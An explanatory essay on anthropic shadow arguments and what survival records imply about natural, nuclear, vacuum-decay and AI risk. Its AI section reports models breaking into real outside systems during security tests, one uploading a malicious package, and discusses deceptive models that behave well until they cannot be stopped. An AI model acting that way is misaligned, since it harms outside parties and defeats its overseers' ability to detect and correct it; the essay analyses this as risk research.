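An example from the discussion of Thomas's paper shows how much the answer depends on the reference class. Each planet has one person in year 1 and, if it survives, another in year 2. At the end of year 1, a catastrophe kills everyone on a planet with a probability of either 50% or 10%, and you initially consider the two equally likely. You then find that you are living in year 2. With a single planet, the probability that the risk is 50% falls from 50% to 36% under both SSA and SIA. Finnveden calculated that with two planets it falls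 to 38.5% under SSA and still to 36% under SIA. With a very large number of planets, the SSA figure is 41%. It stays at 50% only if the reference class excludes everyone who lived in year 1.

Trammell, a commenter who had set up the one-planet version, doubted that the gap between 36% and 41% is an anthropic shadow. SSA favours worlds where few people ever live, because you are more likely to be any particular person in such a world. This is the reasoning behind the doomsday argument that humanity probably has a short future. The original shadow argument was instead that a long run of survival should hardly reassure us.

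Turchin proposed a narrow class that sounds natural, the observers who think about anthropics. Most of them began in the 1990s or later, after the Cold War, and a nuclear war would have left fewer of them. Turchin thinks this brings the shadow back. The shadow would still require many worlds, since in a universe with one civilisation the existence of anybody in the class is evidence that the civilisation survived.

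Turchin's choice of reference class is hard to defend in any case. Before the Cold War, a sensible person could have said that surviving it would be a good sign. With Turchin's class, they would have to take this back as soon as they survived. Brewer and colleagues show that a reference class gives wrong answers if it leaves out part of the population the question is about. Someone who wants to know what share of the British are Welsh has to treat themselves as a draw from the whole population of the United Kingdom. By that standard, if we ask what share of civilisations survive a nuclear standoff, our class has to include people in civilisations that don't survive.

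It is also unclear what "the same point in history" would mean on another planet. Crisford wonders whether we should count from the formation of the planet, the origin of life or the first use of language. Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument because it depends on a particular choice of reference class, and Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow argument should be rejected for the same reason.

For natural hazards, however, the shadow doesn't depend on such a strange reference class. Survival was informative in the example because people lived in year 1, but for nearly all of Earth's history there was nobody like them. If we remove them, every observer on every planet lives in year 2. With many planets, SSA then leaves the probability at 50% even if the class contains every observer who ever lives. The probability would change only if we included creatures like the dinosaurs in the class.

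Brewer and colleagues quantify Bostrom's point about intelligent life, using a method that combines your existence with an SSA-style draw. If there are a million suitable planets, our existence is evidence only against hypotheses on which observers would arise on fewer than about one in a million of them. A planet must survive billions of years of impacts before observers can arise on it, so the same reasoning should apply to our survival. Someone who accepts SIA can still count our survival as full evidence of safety, because a safer universe has more observers.

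Even under SSA, this defence works only for an unknown rate that all the planets share. Suppose instead that, of a million planets, half are safe enough to have a 50% chance of producing observers and the other half have a 1 in 1,000 chance. About 250,000 safe planets and 500 dangerous ones would then be inhabited, so the odds that we live on a safe one are 500 to 1. Finnveden made the general point in the discussion of Thomas's paper that SSA and SIA agree if the universe contains both kinds of planet. The shadow could therefore make us underestimate how dangerous the universe is for planets in general, but it gives us much less reason to think that Earth in particular is a dangerous planet that has been lucky for a long time.

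### What near misses are still good for

If survival counts as evidence of safety, a long record without a catastrophe is enough to put an upper limit on the catastrophe rate. Critics then don't need near misses to support the estimate. They still need the older limit, 3/(QT), when arguing with someone who accepts SSA, believes there are many inhabited planets and is worried about a danger that all those planets share.

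Near misses are more useful when the record is short. If a hazard has existed for 80 years without causing a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on its rate is still almost 4 catastrophes per century. Suppose the hazard produces 99 near misses for every catastrophe, and a careful search finds none in those 80 years. The limit then drops to about one catastrophe in 2,600 years. Finding dozens of near misses would instead be evidence of danger that survival alone would not have revealed.

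Partial catastrophes also help when we don't know Q. Two survived catastrophes in a million years suggest a rate of about 2 per million years whatever Q is, but the danger to us depends on how many future catastrophes will be fatal. At that rate, the chance of at least one fatal catastrophe in the next million years is 18% if Q is 0.9 and 83% if Q is 0.1. As in the second model of Ćirković and colleagues, having survived two catastrophes favours the higher Q, because the chance of surviving both is 81% if Q is 0.9 and 1% if Q is 0.1.

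## What do the records imply for natural, nuclear and AI risk?

Natural hazards have the longest record. *Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids, eruptions and disease for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to put an upper bound on the chance of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones.

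If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, our species survives 200,000 years with probability e^(−200,000μ). When μ is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000, this probability is one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain upper limit. If we rule out rates that give our species less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long, the limit falls to 1 in 87,000. The 95% standard used for 3/(QT) gives 1 in 67,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

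This calculation counts survival as evidence, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether an anthropic shadow could bias it. A new species might need a long time to develop language, writing and science. Anyone able to date fossils would then find that their species had survived for a long time, however dangerous that time had been.

In their first model, the ability to study the past arises by chance at a constant rate. The strict limit rises only from 6.9 to 8.3 in 100,000 per year, however low that rate is. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly, and would have a history of about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

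The correction is large only if early science is almost impossible. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years, any species that can study its own record has survived that long, so we can't learn the extinction rate from the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, our species would have about 1 chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years (the paper prints 200 million). They doubt anyone can be that sure science couldn't have started unusually early. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

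Thomas thinks the correction is a mistake because it takes for granted that humans became observers and counts only what their long record adds to that. Humans had to survive to become observers, so the fact that they did is also evidence. The full evidence is that humans have lasted 200,000 years and became observers within that time. Its probability is e^(−200,000μ) multiplied by the chance that a species which survives 200,000 years becomes an observer by then. The second factor doesn't depend on μ, so it drops out when we compare rates. This gives the original limit again, even if science always takes exactly 200,000 years.

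Someone who accepts SSA and believes in many inhabited planets can still resist this. For them, other species are better evidence, because we could study an antelope species whether or not it had survived. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, about 38 times lower than their strict limit. Species in the human family typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. This is good evidence against a high hidden rate of events that kill one species, but much weaker evidence about events that sterilise a planet, since all these species lived on a planet that was never sterilised.

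### Did Toba nearly kill everyone?

The Toba eruption in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, was probably the largest of the last 2.6 million years. Ćirković and colleagues based their volcano example on it, and in that example they gave humanity a 10% chance of surviving. Some researchers have argued that Toba caused a "volcanic winter" and reduced our species to a small number of survivors. If so, it was a partial catastrophe that nearly caused human extinction.

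Recent evidence mostly points the other way. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) studied sediment from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. The sediment forms a dark and a light layer each year, and Toba's ash lies within it, so they could follow the aftermath season by season. They found a drought that lasted less than two years and cooling of probably no more than 0.5°C. They conclude that the eruption is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa.

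The evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reported stone tools from before and after the eruption. The archaeologist Stanley Ambrose, who had argued for the population crash, told National Geographic (2020) that a river could have carried the ash or the tools to the site. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026) still suggests that Toba may have wiped out the local population in south-east Arabia. But the gap in the rockshelter's record runs from 80,000 to 60,000 years ago, which is too long to attribute to one eruption.

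Toba looks like an event that humanity was likely to survive. If it had nearly killed everyone, other animals should have suffered too, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that most great apes show no population crash at that time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. A believer in the shadow could say that we would find human survivors in our past however unlikely survival was, but that wouldn't explain the ape record, because our existence doesn't depend on those apes. If Q was at least 0.9, the overconfidence factor for eruptions of this size is at most 1.11, compared with 5.5 in the example.

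Smaller supereruptions, of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres, may happen as often as once every 17,000 years, although an older estimate was once every 1.1 million years. At the higher rate, humans have lived through about 12. If each eruption had a 22% chance of killing everyone, the chance of our species surviving all of them was only about 5%.

### Vacuum decay and particle colliders

Vacuum decay has a Q of 0, so it leaves no partial catastrophes to count. It also leaves no recognisable near misses, because a collision that almost triggered vacuum decay would look like any other collision.

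In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees published the classic argument that colliders won't trigger vacuum decay. Cosmic rays are particles that cross space at enormous energies, and they sometimes hit each other. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that many such collisions, with energies up to 100 million TeV, have happened in the part of the past that could have affected us. Accelerators barely exceeded 1 TeV when he wrote this. If collisions like these could trigger vacuum decay, the destruction would have spread at the speed of light and reached us already.

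Jaffe, Busza and colleagues used the argument in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), a safety review for a collider at Brookhaven. They wrote that "our existence is evidence" that no decay has happened in our past. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) also relied on the continued existence of the universe.

Ćirković and colleagues called Hut and Rees's argument "partially misleading" because it ignores the anthropic bias. "Partially" is fair, because only half of the argument depends on our survival. The other half, that nature produces such collisions far more often than we do, rests on measurements of cosmic rays. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) treats the omission of the bias as a flaw, though it isn't one if Thomas is right. The paper also points out that nobody noticed the omission until the Brookhaven collider had run for five years.

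In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the argument without using our survival. This is easy for some disasters. If collisions could create particles that turn planets into black holes or strange matter, we should see the damage elsewhere, but the other planets are intact and many stars are over 10 billion years old. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because we could see it only at the moment it destroyed us.

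They turned instead to the ages of planets. Suppose vacuum decay usually destroys a region of space within a billion years. Few late planets would then get the chance to form, so nearly all observers would live on early ones. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is rather late. If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, and τ is the typical time before decay, the formation times that observers find are distributed in proportion to

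f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

The time observers take to evolve cancels out. Using simulations of planet formation for f(t), Tegmark and Bostrom found that τ is at least 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and at least 1.1 billion with 99.9%. They rounded the second figure to a limit of one catastrophe per billion years. Since natural collisions should be at least 1,000 times as likely to cause a disaster as the collider, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year.

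Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that most catastrophes can't destroy a planet before it exists. An asteroid that arrives before a planet forms can't sterilise it, so Earth's late formation is no evidence about how often asteroids sterilise planets. The objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would also prevent later planets from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use formation times only for vacuum decay, and thank Kent for spotting loopholes. Kent also noted that, under the most cautious assumptions of Jaffe and colleagues, the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10, which would make the limit for accelerators 1 in 10 billion per year.

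Thomas's simpler method uses the age of the universe, 13.7 billion years. The universe would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting that long if τ were below about 4.5 billion years. So for someone who accepts the argument from planet ages, refusing to count survival as evidence weakens the limit on τ by less than a factor of two. This is a surprisingly small anthropic shadow for a hazard with a Q of 0.

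Physicists still use both kinds of reasoning. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey in which 11 of 20 experts gave a 0% chance that even arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay. Four respondents argued that it would have happened already, while three cited physical obstacles such as the energy required. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) describes a physical obstacle. About 1,000 Higgs bosons would have to overlap to start the decay, and the chance that a collision produces this arrangement is exponentially small. This calculation doesn't use our survival as evidence, though it does depend on the physics being right.

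### Ten close calls and no nuclear war

The nuclear record contains many close calls but no nuclear exchange. Reed (2022), in *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, a longer version of the forum argument, describes four:

- In 1961 a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs crashed over North Carolina. On one of the bombs, a single switch prevented a detonation.
- During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Vasili Arkhipov opposed the rest of a Soviet submarine's crew, who wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo.
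- In 1980 somebody dropped a wrench in an Arkansas missile silo. The missile exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead didn't detonate.
- In 1995 a scientific rocket looked like an incoming missile, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate.

Galef's 25% for many such events is lower than Reed's 50%. The table shows how often ten independent close calls would all end peacefully:

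| Chance of war at each close call | Chance that all ten end peacefully |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

If the absence of war counts as ordinary evidence, ten near misses without a war put the average chance of war per near miss below about 26%, at 95% confidence. Galef's estimate is only just within that limit.

One explanation is that the estimates are too high. The record favours 5% over 25% by about 11 to 1. There are also specific reasons to doubt the higher estimates. Reed assumes that the Arkansas warhead had a 50% chance of detonating, and that a detonation would have led to global nuclear war. But American officers would have known that their own missile had exploded, so they might well not have blamed the Soviet Union.

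Luck is a second explanation. A 5.6% chance comes up about once in 18 tries, so we can't rule out that each crisis was as dangerous as Galef thought. The two explanations could also both be partly true, since if the risk was 10% per close call, we would have needed only a little luck.

Reed prefers a third explanation, that there are many worlds and selection hides the ones that had a war. But as we saw earlier, even if a war would kill 95% of the population, observing peace favours a 5% chance of war over a 95% chance by about two to one.

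That result also depends on a narrow reference class, the people alive in the 2020s in worlds that were identical until the first nuclear test. The argument no longer works if the class includes people from all times, although Reed says it does. Suppose we add the roughly 100 billion people who lived earlier, and today's population is 8 billion in a peaceful world and 0.4 billion after a war. If the chance of war was 5% rather than 95%, a random member of the class is about 18 times as likely to be living today in a peaceful world. With no selection effect, the ratio would be 19.

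Sandberg has reportedly used near-miss statistics to estimate that selection changes the risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two. The first two explanations can therefore account for nearly all of the record of peace. It matters a great deal for policy which of them is right, and the record alone can't settle that. Studying in detail what would have happened next in each incident would help more.

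None of this directly concerns extinction, since most people who study nuclear war expect survivors. But the extinction risk from nuclear war could still exceed the risk from natural causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their strict limit for natural causes.

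### What can a few years of AI show?

Our ancestors' survival is little evidence about dangers they never faced, and Snyder-Beattie et al. and Tegmark and Bostrom both exclude such dangers from their limits. For AI we have only a few years of relevant experience. Three years without a catastrophe would give a 95% upper limit of one catastrophe per year, even if we count survival as full evidence. The formula also assumes a constant rate, whereas developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. If the danger begins with a model that nobody has built yet, we have no record of it. The absence of an AI catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of safety, even without an anthropic shadow.

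Smaller failures might be more informative. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but did not find that they had tried to conceal anything in these cases.

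The four incidents were actual unauthorised intrusions, not near misses for intrusion. They could count as near misses for a more damaging cyberattack, since much the same behaviour might have hit a hospital or a power grid. It's a stretch to call them near misses for extinction, because a model would also have had to gain lasting power, resist every attempt to stop it, and do something that killed everyone. Nobody knows the chance of all that, so we can't estimate a rate of extinction from four incidents in the way we might estimate a rate of nuclear war from a count of false alarms. The incidents do show that a model can carry on despite signs that its actions have real consequences, which would matter in a worse accident too.

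We can extrapolate from small AI failures to large ones only if the same process produces both. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give a reason to expect warnings. People normally let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system that badly misunderstands its instructions should fail at that stage, when the damage is still limited.

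Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers can only experiment on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough. A model with goals its developers would block also has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Its good record would then be misleading because it was hiding its goals, rather than because its failures had left no one alive to observe them.

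The 2026 incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since these models failed visibly and their developer found out. But reckless models are easier to detect than careful, deceptive ones, which could produce no such incidents. A fall in the number of incidents could therefore mean either that models had become safer or that they had become better at hiding misbehavior.

### Reading the shadow into the news

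Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, tried to use the shadow to predict events. The argument relies on a version of SSA that treats your present moment as a random draw from all moments of experience, including future ones. Worlds that survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work, might contain vast numbers of future observers, some of them in simulations of our own time, so we should expect to be in such a world. If AGI is close and usually fatal, Karlin reasons, something will probably delay it. The main candidates are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and an AI-linked bioterrorist attack that turns the world against AI.

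Karlin expects such a world to look increasingly strange beforehand, and mentions the long war in Ukraine, the rise in armed conflict and the unlikely origins of Taiwan's chip industry. Karlin also acknowledges that the sampling assumption may be false, that AGI may be distant or turn out safe without much effort, and that a delay could be more dangerous than going ahead.

One commenter replied that this was belief in "literal magic just because we've renamed it", no better than saying that God protects civilisation from extinction. The comparison is harsh, but strange events are poor evidence for the theory because many would happen even if it were false. Karlin puts the ordinary risk of a war between the United States and China by 2050 at between 10% and 50%. Even if the theory made such a war certain, the war would favour it by only 10 to 1 at the low estimate and 2 to 1 at the high one.

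Turchin replied to the commenter that Earth's climate has stayed habitable for billions of years through what look like several lucky escapes. But he also objected to Karlin's argument on the grounds that a delay makes our position more typical only if it adds enough observers to outnumber everyone who lived before the war. Turchin thinks that would take about 1,000 years at roughly our present level of civilisation, but Karlin expects a conventional war to delay AGI by only about five years.
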